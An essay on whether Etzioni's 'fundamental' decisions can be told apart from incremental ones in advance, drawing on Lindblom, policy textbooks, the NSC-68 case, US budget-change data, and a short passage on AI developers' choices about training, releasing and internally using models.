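# Whether fundamental and incremental decisions can be told apart in advance

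## Etzioni's two kinds of decision

Mixed scanning is a method of decision-making that the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed in 1967 for governments and other large organisations. It depends on dividing decisions into two classes. A fundamental decision, such as the US Congress declaring war, sets the direction or context for many later ones. An incremental decision, such as Congress adding two per cent to an agency's budget, slightly changes an existing policy. Etzioni advised studying the few fundamental decisions broadly and handling the rest in small steps.

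The advice is only useful to someone who can tell fundamental decisions from incremental ones before deciding. A war and a two per cent rise are easy to tell apart. The first small appropriation for a new programme is harder to classify, because it looks much like the two per cent rise but may turn out, thirty years later, to have started something enormous, or nothing may come of it. The textbook chapter *Policy Adoption* gives an American example, Social Security, the public pension system, which a long run of incremental decisions turned into a very different programme from the one Congress set up in 1935. It would be hard to identify the vote that changed its direction.

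Advance classification sorts a decision as fundamental or incremental by what people know before its consequences appear, while hindsight classification sorts it by the consequences it turned out to have. Mixed scanning needs advance classification, but Etzioni's critics doubt that he ever supplied it. Some call his sorting circular, and others hold that fundamental decisions can be identified only by their consequences.

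### Lindblom's small steps

Etzioni was answering the political scientist Charles Lindblom. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could begin by listing every value at stake in order of importance, such as full employment, reasonable business profits and the safety of small savings. The administrator would then rate every possible outcome by how much of each value it delivers, list every possible policy, and compare them all. Those policies would have to range from abolishing all prices and markets to removing every public control.

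The administrator could instead try to keep prices level, perhaps also considering employment, and disregard most other values. Lindblom called the exhaustive procedure the root method and this more modest one the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons". The root method involves settling one's values before analysing policies, whereas in the branch method, according to the summary of the article in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, choosing the goals and analysing the action are closely intertwined. For example, an official works out how much unemployment is tolerable by comparing two actual policies, one of which brings slightly more of it.

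The theory that grew out of this is usually called incrementalism. As *Policy Adoption* summarizes it, the decision-maker considers only a few alternatives, all close to existing policy, and only the important consequences of each. The problem is continually redefined as work on it proceeds, and it has no single right answer. A policy is judged good if analysts can agree on it, even if they do not agree that it is the best means to a shared end. The aim is to relieve present ills more than to reach a future goal.

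Lindblom had good reasons for favoring incremental decisions. Nobody has the time or the information for the root method. Political opponents find it easier to agree on a modification than on an all-or-nothing change. Nobody can foresee the effects of a policy very well, and small steps limit the harm from a mistake.

That last reason seems to me-too obvious to dispute until one asks what it assumes.

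The branch method assumes that the next step can undo the last one. *Policy Adoption* notes that an airport can't easily be moved to the other side of town, and that even a half-built one creates pressure to finish it. The chapter uses this example against the root method, because past commitments rule out alternatives that an exhaustive analyst would want to weigh. The example is at least as much of a problem for the branch method, because the vote to clear the ground and pour the first concrete may be a small item in that year's budget but still settles where the roads and hotels will go.

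### Etzioni's reply

Etzioni made two complaints about incrementalism. The first was that policy made by bargaining among interested parties will reflect the interests of the strongest and best organised, and neglect people who have neither power nor organisation. The second, which is the relevant one here, was that the theory does not cover great decisions, such as a declaration of war. These are few, but they often provide the context in which officials later make many small ones.

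If Etzioni was right, counting decisions is a poor way to judge between the two theories. Nearly every decision in a war is incremental (another battalion, another supply contract), so a researcher who counted them would conclude that the government muddles through. The count would be accurate but would not explain why there was a war. Much of the early evidence for incrementalism came from loosely similar counts. Etzioni's *On Incrementing a Hurricane* cites two studies of "incrementing", Richard Fenno's *The Power of the Purse* and a paper on budgeting in the Department of Agriculture, and both are about budgets. Etzioni had his own budget figures, from which he drew the opposite conclusion.

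Etzioni's complaint was part of a larger programme. In *The Active Society* (1968), he classed Western democracies as "drifting" societies, which Kesselring (2009), in *The Active Society Revisited*, explains as societies that are weak at building consensus and even weaker at steering themselves by it. Etzioni wanted them to anticipate social and technological change rather than mostly react to it, so he was unlikely to be satisfied with a theory that starts from existing policy and considers only options close to it.

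Etzioni did not want to go back to the root method either, because he accepted that governments lack complete information and unlimited time, and that their goals are often ambiguous. He meant mixed scanning to provide some of the root method's breadth using only the time and information that a real organisation has.

### Two cameras

Etzioni explained the method with the example of a government setting up a worldwide system of weather satellites. A strict follower of the root method would use highly detailed cameras to photograph the entire sky as often as possible. The pictures would be expensive to analyse and would probably overwhelm the people who had to act on them, for example by seeding clouds that might grow into hurricanes.

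An incrementalist would point the cameras at places where trouble had recently developed, and perhaps at a few nearby regions. This takes few resources, but it would miss a storm forming somewhere unexpected.

In Etzioni's analogy, mixed scanning uses two cameras. A wide-angle camera covers the whole sky without much detail, and a second camera zooms in on the areas that seem to analysts, from the first camera's pictures, to need a closer look. Etzioni admitted that this arrangement might overlook places "in which only a detailed camera could reveal trouble", but he argued that it was less likely than the incrementalist's single camera to miss an obvious trouble spot in unfamiliar territory.

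The wide camera corresponds to the step that sorts decisions into fundamental and incremental. Someone can misclassify a fundamental decision as incremental (a miss), like overlooking a small cloud that becomes a hurricane, or an incremental decision as fundamental (a false alarm), which wastes the time of the people who examine decisions in detail.

The satellite example suits the method better than most decisions would. Meteorologists have watched many storms, so they know what a dangerous cloud looks like from far away. They can also take another picture tomorrow, and taking today's does not affect the weather. A cabinet choosing whether to enter a war has few earlier cases to go by, and its choice changes the situation it is assessing.

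Etzioni did allow for decisions to be reviewed as they are carried out. In Kesselring's account of *The Active Society*, decision-makers move back and forth between "contextual" and "specific" decisions. They carry out decisions and release resources in stages, checking at each stage whether new options have appeared and whether the surrounding conditions have changed. They also watch how their means affect their ends, since some means can discredit the objective they serve. Half a century after the original article, Etzioni's *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (2016) still included rules for dividing resources between the higher and lower levels and for changing the proportions as the situation changes.

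This allows reclassification, which means moving a decision to the other class when new information arrives. Reclassification makes an early mistake less harmful, as long as the information arrives while there is still something left to decide.

Regular reviews help for a similar reason, since they don't require anyone to classify a decision first. The political scientists David Rosenbloom and Robert Kravchuk, cited in *Policy Adoption*, think the US government already practises mixed scanning from time to time. Their examples are the Council of Economic Advisers, which watches the whole economy and warns the president of particular trouble spots, and the five- or ten-year budget projections that agencies draw up to see where their yearly adjustments are leading. An agency makes such a projection whether or not anyone suspects that this year's budget is fundamental.

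It is less certain that large organisations would act on what they saw, and Etzioni himself gives some of the best reasons for doubt. He held that decision-makers with more power to mobilise can realistically do more scanning. But on Kesselring's reading, he also thought that governments and other very large organisations are worse than individuals at testing their beliefs against reality, so the organisations best able to scan may also be the most inclined to misread what they find. When a person ignores the facts, other people soon point it out, but a government can hold a mistaken view for years, partly because it is strong enough to bend its surroundings to fit the view, and partly because its leaders are some distance from those who bear the results.

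### What makes a decision fundamental

Etzioni's definitions of the two kinds of decision changed little over the years. In the 1967 article, fundamental processes "set basic directions", and incremental ones prepare for fundamental decisions or work them out afterwards. The 2016 entry has nearly the same wording, with "higher-order" for the fundamental level and "lower-order" for the incremental. The textbook summary adds that fundamental decisions are few and highly significant, and that they often provide the context for many other decisions. Some of these features are much easier to see in advance than others.

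The direction a decision sets is partly visible when it is made, because a legislature can state a goal in the text of a law, where anyone can read it on the day of the vote. No one can yet know whether later decisions will keep to that goal, since legislatures sometimes declare a grand purpose and then decline to fund it.

It is harder to judge in advance whether a decision will set the context for later ones. Some of this dependence is visible at the start, since a law that creates an agency usually lists what the agency may decide. The rest becomes clear only when somebody later finds an option closed. *Policy Adoption* notes that the country's heavy reliance on insurance through employers narrowed what the Clinton administration could propose when it designed a national health programme in the 1990s. An employer who added health cover to a pay package decades earlier had no reason to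 think of it as national policy.

A decision's significance depends on its consequences, which one can only forecast beforehand. The fact that fundamental decisions are few doesn't help classify a single decision, because it describes the whole class, but it can be used to check a proposed rule. A rule that marks half of a government's decisions as fundamental brings back the root method and its burdens.

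Incremental decisions can prepare for a fundamental decision or work one out, and the preparing role is harder to apply. An official who is working out a fundamental decision can name it because it has already been made, but an official who is preparing for one may not know what it is, because it has not been made and may never be. A worse problem arises if the preparations go so far that the fundamental decision becomes a formality, because it is then unclear why the preparations should count as the incremental part.

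A declaration of war avoids nearly all of these difficulties, which may be why it is such a good example. It has a legal form, a date and a recorded vote, and nobody who votes for it thinks it is routine. But countries also enter wars in stages without declaring them, and those decisions have no such marker.

These definitions include no quantity that an official could measure when making a decision. Anyone who wants to apply them in advance therefore needs a proxy for importance, a measurable feature such as cost. How well this sorts decisions depends on how closely the proxy tracks importance.

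### Lindblom's ladder

Lindblom returned to the subject in 1979 in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, where he argued that policy steps run along a continuum from small to large. He used monetary policy as an example. Raising or lowering the discount rate, the interest rate at which a central bank lends to commercial banks, is about as incremental as a decision can be. The original decision to use the discount rate as a means of control was a somewhat larger step. Creating the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was even larger, though Lindblom still counted it as incremental. Abolishing money would not be incremental. He didn't think it mattered exactly where one draws the line, so long as people understood that the steps differ in degree.

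This is hard to fault as a point about size, but Lindblom measured size by distance from existing policy, while Etzioni was asking how much a decision shapes later ones. These criteria give different results on the second rung of the ladder. Adopting the discount rate as an instrument was a fairly modest change, but it created the context for every later rise or cut in the rate. There is a good case for calling it fundamental on Etzioni's definition. The case is even stronger for creating the Federal Reserve, which Lindblom classed as incremental. A large decision can also fail to be fundamental. A government might make a huge one-off payment that departs sharply from past practice but has little influence on anything it does afterwards.

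Lindblom's measure has a practical advantage because an official can usually say beforehand how far a proposal departs from current policy. However, officials cannot use it to tell in advance whether a small step will commit everyone.

The continuum does not solve Etzioni's problem either. He could give up the sharp line and let the amount of study rise gradually with the importance of the decision, and his 2016 remark about shifting the proportions between levels is already close to this. But he would still need to know which of two decisions deserved more study before the consequences arrived. Ranking decisions this way requires the same foresight as sorting them into two kinds.

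### The choices in AI

Companies that build artificial intelligence face several recurring choices of this kind. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the weights, using huge quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier model is among the most capable of its time.

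One example is the decision whether to train a larger model. The developer can estimate the cost and the training compute before starting, and might use them as proxies for how fundamental the decision is, but the finished model's abilities are much harder to estimate. A larger model built to a familiar design is a small change in Lindblom's sense, yet it may still acquire abilities that change the decisions everyone faces next.

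Another is whether to publish a model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, alter it, or remove its safeguards. The developer can stop offering the download, but it cannot recall copies people have already made. The developer can know this in advance, whatever people later do with the model.

A developer can also release a model to the public without releasing the weights. The model stays on the company's computers, and people use it through a website, an app or an interface for other software. The company can still change, restrict or switch off the model, at least in principle. But customers who have built products on it will object, and after a while withdrawal may be much harder than it seemed at release.

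Internal use is the developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public can use the model too. Staff might have it write software, run experiments or help build the next model. Internal use can begin one team at a time, without an announcement or a launch date, and it's quite possible that nobody in the company will remember deciding to start.

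## The objections that the sorting is circular or possible only in hindsight

Two British textbooks from 1984 object that Etzioni never explained how to tell fundamental decisions from incremental ones, which is a milder complaint than circularity. One is Ham and Hill's *The Policy Process in the Modern Capitalist State*, whose chapter on decision-making also appears in *Health Policy* (1992), a course reader from the Department of Public Health & Policy. Ham and Hill cite Smith and May (1980), who thought the whole debate between rational and incremental models artificial and remarked that "fundamental decisions in one context are incremental in another and vice versa". Ham and Hill argue that Etzioni therefore should have given criteria for distinguishing the two.

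Hogwood and Gunn object to Etzioni's satellite analogy. They point out that he gives criteria for deciding which clouds deserve a closer look, but none for deciding which policy issues do. A camera can cover the earth's surface in a simple pattern, but nobody has a comparable map of society.

Neither book describes the sorting as circular or argues that only consequences can reveal a fundamental decision. *Policy Adoption*, a later textbook treatment, explains mixed scanning without raising any objection to the sorting. The complaint in the textbooks leaves open whether Etzioni could have supplied the criteria. There are three arguments that he could not. The regress argument is that one has to study a decision fully to learn whether it deserves full study. The hindsight argument is that "fundamental" just means "had large consequences". The boundary argument is that importance is a matter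 of degree, with no natural dividing line. Smith and May's remark resembles the boundary argument. The other two arguments go further than that remark or either textbook, so it would be unfair to attribute them to those authors.

### The regress

Suppose a health ministry has forty proposals to consider and the staff to study two of them properly. The regress argument goes like this:

1. To know whether a proposal deserves full study, the ministry must know how important it is.
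2. Only a full study shows how important a proposal is.
3. So the ministry must fully study all forty in order to find the two that deserve it.

If this is right, sorting saves no work at all, and mixed scanning is the root method with an extra step.

The argument has a weak premise, that only a full study shows a decision's importance. A brief look can also show it, though less reliably. An official who reads a single page about each proposal will notice that one closes a hospital and another redesigns a form. Etzioni's wide-angle camera is supposed to do this, and the argument leaves out the possibility that a quick, broad look can come before a detailed study.

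Hogwood and Gunn offer the official a long list of questions for this stage, which they call "issue filtration", or "deciding how to decide". The questions include whether the decision will be hard to reverse, whether later officials will cite it as a precedent, whether it will affect the work of other agencies, and for how many years it will tie up money and staff. They mention that Robert McNamara, the US Defense Secretary for most of the 1960s, used to warn colleagues against options that would "foreclose" others. An official could answer many of these questions roughly in an afternoon.

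Hogwood and Gunn's question of whether an analysis will repay its cost is harder than the others on the list, because the answer depends on what the analysis finds. The regress argument is correct here, and an official can only guess from how useful similar analyses have been.

A critic can also object that somebody had to decide how broad the quick look should be, and that this decision presumably deserved some study too. Ham and Hill describe an answer from the political scientist Yehezkel Dror, who in the 1960s wanted governments to put resources into "policy-making on how to make policy". An organisation can study its sorting rule once, at length, and then use it on thousands of decisions, so the study adds very little work per decision. Someone still has to choose where to stop, as in any inquiry.

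The regress argument therefore doesn't show that sorting is impossible, though it leaves open how often a quick look goes wrong. Hogwood and Gunn give a reason to expect errors in the cases that matter most. They observe that comprehensive planning is easiest when information is plentiful and the future resembles the past, which is also when an organisation needs it least. The first evidence of a break with the past usually consists of what they call "weak signals", which a quick look can easily miss.

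In practice, people may also not use the broad look even after they have taken it. Since 1988 the Dutch culture minister has had to present a general statement of cultural policy every four years, together with a plan of grants that is supposed to follow from it. *Planning in Dutch cultural policy* (Blokland, 1993) treats this as an attempt at mixed scanning. The broad look is scheduled, like an agency's five-year budget projection. But in March 1992 the Arts Council published 1,040 pages of advice on 316 grant applications, and from then on the press wrote almost entirely about the institutions that might lose their funding, while Blokland found no reports on the general aims.

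### The hindsight argument

According to the hindsight argument, a decision is fundamental if it had large consequences. Because nobody can observe consequences before they occur, the argument goes, nobody can know that a decision is fundamental when making it. People could therefore follow the advice to study fundamental decisions broadly only when it is too late to be useful.

Under this definition, nobody can know in advance which decisions are fundamental. Officials don't need to know, because sorting decisions is much like forecasting the weather. A forecaster who gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on a day that stays dry has not necessarily made a mistake. The outcome alone doesn't show whether a forecast was sound. If an official classes a small grant as incremental and approves it, and a chain of unforeseeable accidents then ruins the ministry, the classification has proved wrong,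 but it may still have been sensible.

For familiar kinds of decision, at least, there is some basis for the forecasts this reply depends on. In *Opening up Decision Making*, a critique of how management scholars study decisions, Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) note that some issues have a known and pervasive effect on what an organisation does later: large mergers, changes of ownership, appointments to key posts and redesigns of the organisation's structure. Their example is the food company General Mills, which brought in a team of outside managers. The newcomers sold divisions that had been the core of the business and spent the proceeds on acquisitions, which increased the power of the finance group they had also brought in. The consumer foods group also gained power because fewer large divisions were competing for funds. Eventually the leaders of those two groups were the contenders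 for the chairmanship. The people who hired the outside managers could hardly have predicted all of this, but they could have known that a change at the top is the sort of decision that starts such chains of events.

Knowledge of this kind is about classes of decision, so it helps less when a decision is the first of its class. The official then has to rely on general features, such as how hard the decision is to reverse.

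The reply also makes failure harder to detect. If a sound forecast may prove wrong, the outcome doesn't establish whether the official sorted the decision well. An official could excuse almost anything this way. One could check a long series of forecasts by counting. Of the decisions to which officials gave a one-in-ten chance of large consequences, about a tenth should have had them. One can test a single decision only by examining what the official knew and how the official reasoned, which requires documents that predate the outcome. Later recollections are less reliable. Langley and colleagues cite a warning by the management scholar Charles Schwenk that people in interviews may recall a decision as more logical and orderly than it was.

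The hindsight argument is right that the word "miss" can be applied only after the event, but it does not follow that all sorting must wait until then. How much this matters in practice depends on how much evidence of importance was available beforehand, which will vary by decision.

### The missing boundary

The main premise of the boundary argument comes from Lindblom's continuum. If importance varies by degrees, no point separates incremental decisions from fundamental ones. The argument also assumes that a method must have such a point to treat the two kinds differently. It concludes that any line is arbitrary, and that mixed scanning treats two nearly identical decisions very differently for no good reason.

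A vague boundary still leaves clear cases on either side. No exact height separates a hill from a mountain, but Everest is clearly a mountain. Ham and Hill complain that Etzioni gave no criteria, but a few lines later they concede that, although people will go on disputing the distinction, "in many cases it is not difficult to identify fundamental decisions". Their examples are whether to build nuclear reactors for energy, whether to explore space, whether to develop supersonic passenger aircraft, and whether to rely on nuclear weapons. They even find support in *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), by Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke, which states that people in any society tend to agree on which changes are important.

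This concession is weaker than it seems. By 1984 all four of Ham and Hill's examples had long public histories, so readers may have found them easy to classify partly because they knew what had happened. All four are also enormous, named programmes that no government was likely to begin by oversight, whereas a sorting rule is most useful for decisions whose importance is less obvious. Agreement that a decision is important also doesn't prove that it is, because a whole society can be confident and mistaken.

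A better reply is that people use arbitrary lines all the time. A voting age of eighteen is workable even though people's judgement doesn't suddenly change on that birthday. The harm an arbitrary line does depends on how many important decisions fall just below it, and on whether anyone can get a decision under it, for example by splitting an expensive project into two cheaper ones.

Smith and May's remark raises a separate problem, because a decision's rank can change with the context even if everyone agrees where the line is. Closing a village school is a fundamental decision for the village and a minor one for the education ministry. Hogwood and Gunn similarly note that a sum which is significant for a small agency is almost nothing to a large one. These rankings do not contradict each other as long as one says whose decisions one is sorting. But the ministry does the sorting, and it may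 correctly class the closure as incremental for itself, so that nobody takes a broad look on behalf of the village. Etzioni accused incrementalists of neglecting people without power or organisation, but his own method can also neglect them if the powerful choose the context.

### What counts as one decision

The arguments so far all assume that there is a decision to classify, but Langley and colleagues doubt that there always is. They take "decision" to mean a commitment to act, and they suggest that observers often supply the commitment afterwards to explain an action.

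In their example, a company announces that it will build a factory. The minutes of a board meeting record the decision and its date, but the owner may have made up her mind six months earlier, while visiting the site. It is also unclear what she committed the company to. The managers may regard the factory as a minor question about where to put a plant or as a major commitment to expand in the market, and the minutes are compatible with both. An official would classify the decision differently depending on which description was available.

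In other cases there may be no single decision to describe. Langley and colleagues retell a story about a large car firm whose top managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Someone may have decided, but it is also possible that nobody did. One person may have made a clay model of a speculative design, another may have seen what it would mean for the engineers, and after thousands of further choices about bumpers, assembly lines and advertising, the company had a new car. They also quote an executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors."

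Langley and colleagues call this "snowballing", the reverse of "nesting", in which a large decision comes first and smaller ones fill in the details. Nesting fits Etzioni's account well. Snowballing is a much worse problem for advance classification than an ordinary misclassification, because every official along the way can classify their own decision correctly. The clay model and each bumper were incremental decisions. The car was not, but nobody was ever presented with it as a choice.

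Ham and Hill think that people in many organisations justify what they do by saying that things have always been done that way, without referring to any fundamental decision. Unplanned drift may be more common than Etzioni assumed.

According to Langley and colleagues, researchers usually start with an action, such as the purchase of a computer, assume that somebody must have decided on it, and look for the moment of decision. They generally find one. A historian who knows that a programme became enormous can likewise pick out an early memo and call it the fundamental decision, although its author and readers had no reason to treat it differently from the other memos of that week.

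One response is to sort something larger than single decisions. Langley and colleagues recommend following "issue streams", which are matters that an organisation deals with over a long time. These matters produce actions along the way, only some of them through identifiable decisions. An official can ask where a stream is heading even if no single step looks large.

The chemical company du Pont did something like this. From 1908 it added groups of products one at a time, mostly to use spare capacity, and it did not formally define a strategy of diversification until 1917. This reclassification took nine years but was still useful, because the strategy then guided many later decisions. The company also considered and rejected a new structure, with separate divisions for its product groups, three times before adopting it in 1921. Each rejection left the question open, so treating such a decision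 too lightly may cause only some delay. Treating an irreversible commitment too lightly is more serious because it can take away the chance to choose.

People can also reclassify a decision without being free to change it. In the Dutch system that Blokland describes, a new minister could not alter the four-year plan alone, because it was a contract between the government and the institutions. People also often commit themselves further to a course they have chosen, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. The officials best placed to see that a project is snowballing may therefore be the least willing to say so.

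### Trial and error without sorting

Those who defended incrementalism after Lindblom held, roughly, that if sorting decisions is so difficult, it may be better to avoid it. Weiss and Woodhouse (1992) questioned four long-standing criticisms of incrementalism: that it has no goals, is conservative, suits only a limited range of situations, and discourages analysis. They were more troubled that scholars had never made a sustained effort to explain how practitioners could become better incrementalists. In their view, people rarely understand complex social problems well, and the useful question is how to act fairly intelligently anyway.

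The case for trial and error follows from this. An organisation treats every decision as a possible mistake, takes a step small enough that it could survive failure, watches the results and adjusts. It doesn't have to predict which steps will prove fundamental, because it expects to find out while mistakes are still easy to correct. Hogwood and Gunn give the example of a small traffic scheme in Bradford. If the scheme works, other towns can copy it, and it may eventually become national policy without anyone having formally analysed it or classified it as fundamental or incremental beforehand.

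This is sensible for traffic in Bradford because the town can start small, see fairly soon whether the traffic is moving, and take the signs down again. Other policies lack one or more of these features. Hogwood and Gunn contrast the scheme with a fusion reactor, which does nothing below a critical size, so there is no small version to try. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, and space travel required huge outlays before anyone could learn much. Hogwood and Gunn see the clearest case for research and forecasting in advance where the minimum commitment is that large and virtually irreversible.

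Small steps can also commit people, as a half-built airport does, and Blokland criticizes incrementalism for suggesting that the consequences of small steps are always limited. In *Assessing incrementalism*, Pal (2011) compared five of Lindblom's assumptions with later research. The assumptions about the limits of human reasoning and the value of practical knowledge had held up quite well. The assumption that governments can reverse incremental decisions had held up less well, because it conflicts with theories of path dependency, which describe how earlier choices make later ones harder to change.

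Someone who relies on trial and error therefore still has to sort decisions, now into those that can be undone and those that can't. I don't think this is a defeat for Weiss and Woodhouse, because this distinction is often easier to apply. One can check whether a contract has a termination clause, and demolition is permanent, whereas a decision's importance depends on everything that people do afterwards. But reversibility alone is a poor substitute for importance. Demolishing a garden shed is irreversible but trivial. A government can repeal a tax that has shaped the whole economy for years, and a choice that is easy to reverse in its first month may be nearly impossible to reverse in its fifth year.

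Little research exists to decide between the two approaches. A later review, *Incrementalism*, calls incrementalism a spent intellectual force as a coherent strategy of decision-making, and quotes Woodhouse and Collingridge's 1993 judgement that it had not produced a lively research tradition. Mixed scanning's defenders and critics have mostly argued about whether sorting can work, but it would help to know how accurate the sorting has to be.

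### A thousand decisions

In an invented example, an organisation faces 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are fundamental. A quick look correctly flags 80 per cent of the fundamental ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 990. The organisation then has 8 hits, 2 misses and 99 false alarms, and it fully studies the 107 decisions it flagged.

If a quick look takes 1 unit of effort and a full study takes 20, the quick looks take 1,000 units and the full studies 2,140, or 3,140 in total. Studying all 1,000 decisions in full would take 20,000. The organisation saves 16,860 units, even though more than nine in ten of the decisions it flagged were false alarms. At least with these numbers, this answers the regress argument, because a quick look can be quite inaccurate and still save most of the work.

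It is less reassuring about misses. Suppose that a full study would have prevented the harm from both missed decisions, and that one of them is a catastrophe that causes a loss of 100,000 units. The total for the quick look then rises to at least 103,140, much more than the total for studying everything. The organisation is better off with the quick look only if the losses from its two misses add up to less than the 16,860 units it saved.

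The organisation doesn't know beforehand that it will miss the catastrophe. If one of the ten fundamental decisions would be catastrophic when missed, and the quick look has its usual 80 per cent chance of catching it, the expected loss is a fifth of 100,000, or 20,000 units. Adding the 3,140 gives 23,140, only a little more than the cost of studying everything. An organisation that can absorb a bad year might reasonably take that gamble to save effort, but one that would not survive the loss should give little weight to the average.

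As a middle course, the organisation could lower the threshold for flagging a decision in the quick look, so that it flags all ten fundamental decisions but also 40 per cent of the rest.

| Approach | Full studies | Misses | Cost in units, before any harm from misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study everything | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Quick look | 107 | 2 | 3,140 |
| More suspicious quick look | 406 | 0 | 9,120 |

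The extra suspicion that prevents the two misses costs 5,980 units, so it is worthwhile whenever those misses would have cost more. When a miss may be catastrophic, an organisation should therefore accept many more false alarms, but it need not give up sorting.

The example favours mixed scanning because it gives every fundamental decision the same one-in-five chance of escaping notice. Real misses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. A quick look will catch the declaration of war nearly every time and the clay model hardly ever, so if the decision that leads to catastrophe looks as minor as the clay model at first, its chance of escaping notice is far higher than one in five. Flagging more decisions in the quick look may not help much, since the organisation would be adding more that look important and still passing over the one that looks dull.

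The other generous assumption is that somebody knows the figure of 80 per cent. The organisation discovers a false alarm when it completes the full study and finds nothing much, but it doesn't notice a miss until the miss does harm. It could fully study a random sample of the decisions it had passed over, but misses are so rare that the sample would probably contain none. Checking 50 of the 893 unflagged decisions in the example would take another 1,000 units and have about an 11 per cent chance of finding either miss.

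### Four questions for real decisions

We have no hit rate for real cases, but we can still check whether the evidence for sorting them was available in time. We answer four questions about each of the eight cases below.

1. What did people know at the time? The answer has to come from information they had or could easily have obtained, and preferably from documents that predate the outcome.
2. How did those deciding classify the choice? Few of them will have used Etzioni's terms, so the evidence may be how widely they searched for alternatives, how long they took and who had to approve.
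3. What would a rule applied then have said? It must be a rule that someone could have stated and used at that moment, without knowing how things turned out.
4. What happened?

The answers can distinguish failures that look alike afterwards. If a usable rule would have flagged the decision as fundamental but the people deciding treated it as routine, they could have avoided the mistake. If no rule that anyone could have stated at the time would have flagged it, the hindsight objection holds for that case. If the rule flagged the decision and little came of it, that was a false alarm, which may still have been acceptable.

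Cases like these are better evidence about misses than about false alarms, because people write histories of the small decision that led to a war or an oil spill, while hardly anyone writes about a decision that turned out not to matter after a committee studied it for six months.

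## How large a budget change counts as fundamental

Budgets are a natural place to look for the missing boundary between incremental and fundamental decisions, because almost every budget decision has a number. As soon as an agency requests money, anyone can calculate how far the request departs from last year's figure. Political scientists had decades of US federal budgets to study, and several tried to define how large a change must be to no longer count as incremental.

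### Defence spending and the Korean War

Etzioni's main figures in the 1967 article were for US defence spending. It rose from 5 per cent of gross national product (roughly, the value of everything the country produces in a year) in 1950 to 10.3 per cent in 1951, at the start of the Korean War. From 1954 to 1960, after the fighting had ended, it stayed between 9 and 11.3 per cent. Etzioni agreed that the decisions behind the later figures were incremental, but said that officials made them in the context of the decision to fight in Korea.

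Dempster and Wildavsky (1980), in *Modelling the U.S. Federal Spending Process*, describe how officials arrived at such steady figures. In the decade after the Second World War, a very few people on the president's budget staff spent a few weeks estimating revenue, subtracting the spending they could not readily change and then the domestic programmes, and leaving the remainder for the military. This procedure would have kept defence spending fairly steady at almost any level, so it explains the small changes without reference to Korea, but not why defence spending clustered around 10 per cent of national product when it had been 5.

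The jump is easier to see in the later figures than it was in early 1950. According to Time's *Background For War*, the Defense Secretary had asked for about $18 billion for fiscal 1950 and received $13.3 billion under a budget ceiling. In April 1950 President Truman received NSC-68, a policy paper that called for a rapid military build-up against the Soviet Union. *Strategic Change in U.S. Foreign Policy* (Chivvis, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2024) recounts that its main author, Paul Nitze of the State Department, left out a cost estimate on the Secretary of State's advice. Nitze also denied that the paper changed American strategy, apparently because officials would be more likely to accept it if it looked like continuity.

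A rule based on the size of the budget change could not have been applied, because the paper proposing the build-up had no cost estimates. Yet the people around Truman could tell that the proposal was expensive. His Defense Secretary opposed it, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about the effect of so much military spending on industry, and the Bureau of the Budget warned that it could hold back economic growth. A slightly different rule would have worked, which is to count a proposal for a large build-up as fundamental until someone has estimated its cost. Truman more or less applied this rule when he shelved the paper for lack of estimates.

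North Korea invaded the South that June, and within a week Truman had authorised ground troops. No budget figure was available for that decision either, but none was needed, because everyone involved knew they were going to war. The increase in spending came later. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter in a book about Nitze, Truman finally signed the policy paper of that name after the invasion, and the decision meant tripling the defence budget for the next fiscal year. Etzioni's percentages therefore record a fundamental decision some months after Truman took it. They are good evidence that such decisions exist, which was the point in dispute with Lindblom, but an official could not have used them to recognise this one at the time.

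The timing raises another difficulty for mixed scanning, because a week is too short for a broad study. Truman already had one, but Nitze had picked like-minded officials to write it, and they wrote it to win an argument.

### Percentage bands

*Operationalizing Incrementalism* (1975), by the political scientists John Bailey and Robert O'Connor, classifies yearly budget changes by size. Changes of up to 10 per cent are incremental, those of 11 to 30 per cent are intermediate, and larger ones are non-incremental. Bailey and O'Connor complained that scholars used "incremental" both for making budgets by bargaining and for the small changes that were supposed to result. They chose size as the test because they knew of no budget made without bargaining. When they applied their bands to budget figures from earlier studies, they found changes of all three sizes, although scholars had often treated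 such budgets as evidence of incrementalism.

Richard Fenno's figures for 37 domestic agencies over twelve years, which both Wildavsky and Etzioni used, show how much the share of incremental changes depends on the cut-off. Of the 444 yearly changes, 233 (52 per cent) are incremental on Bailey and O'Connor's bands, 144 (32 per cent) are intermediate and 67 (15 per cent) are non-incremental. With a single cut-off at 5 per cent, only a third of the changes would be incremental, and with one at 30 per cent the share would be 85 per cent. Wildavsky could find mostly small changes in these figures, while Etzioni could point to the seven budgets that had more than doubled.

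The data give no reason to prefer one cut-off over another. In *Incrementalism in Appropriations*, Anderson and Harbridge found that scholars had used definitions of "small" ranging from 2 to 30 per cent, and that nobody had said what proportion of changes must be small before a budget counts as incremental. They then tried a range of cut-offs on a larger dataset covering US domestic discretionary spending (non-defence spending that Congress sets each year) from 1955 to 2002, adjusted for inflation. They could also group the same spending at four levels, from whole appropriations bills down to subaccounts, such as help to the states for planting trees.

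Grouped into Bailey and O'Connor's bands, their results are as follows.

| Level at which one counts | Yearly changes | Up to 10% | Over 10%, up to 30% | Over 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaccount | 17,468 | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| Subfunction (a policy area) | 1,799 | 48% | 27% | 24% |
| Agency | 1,011 | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Appropriations bill | 606 | 41% | 24% | 35% |

About half of all changes exceed 10 per cent at every level, which is far too many to study in full. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent would still flag more than a hundred subaccounts a year. Many of these must be false alarms, such as a tree-planting scheme that Congress doubled one year and cut the next.

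The table also shows that the answer depends on which level of the budget is measured. Agencies look steadier than their subaccounts, which fits researchers' long-held suspicion that totals hide variation because gains and losses in different programmes cancel out. But appropriations bills, the largest units, are the least steady. An official who wanted to avoid a full study could report the change at whichever level made it look smallest.

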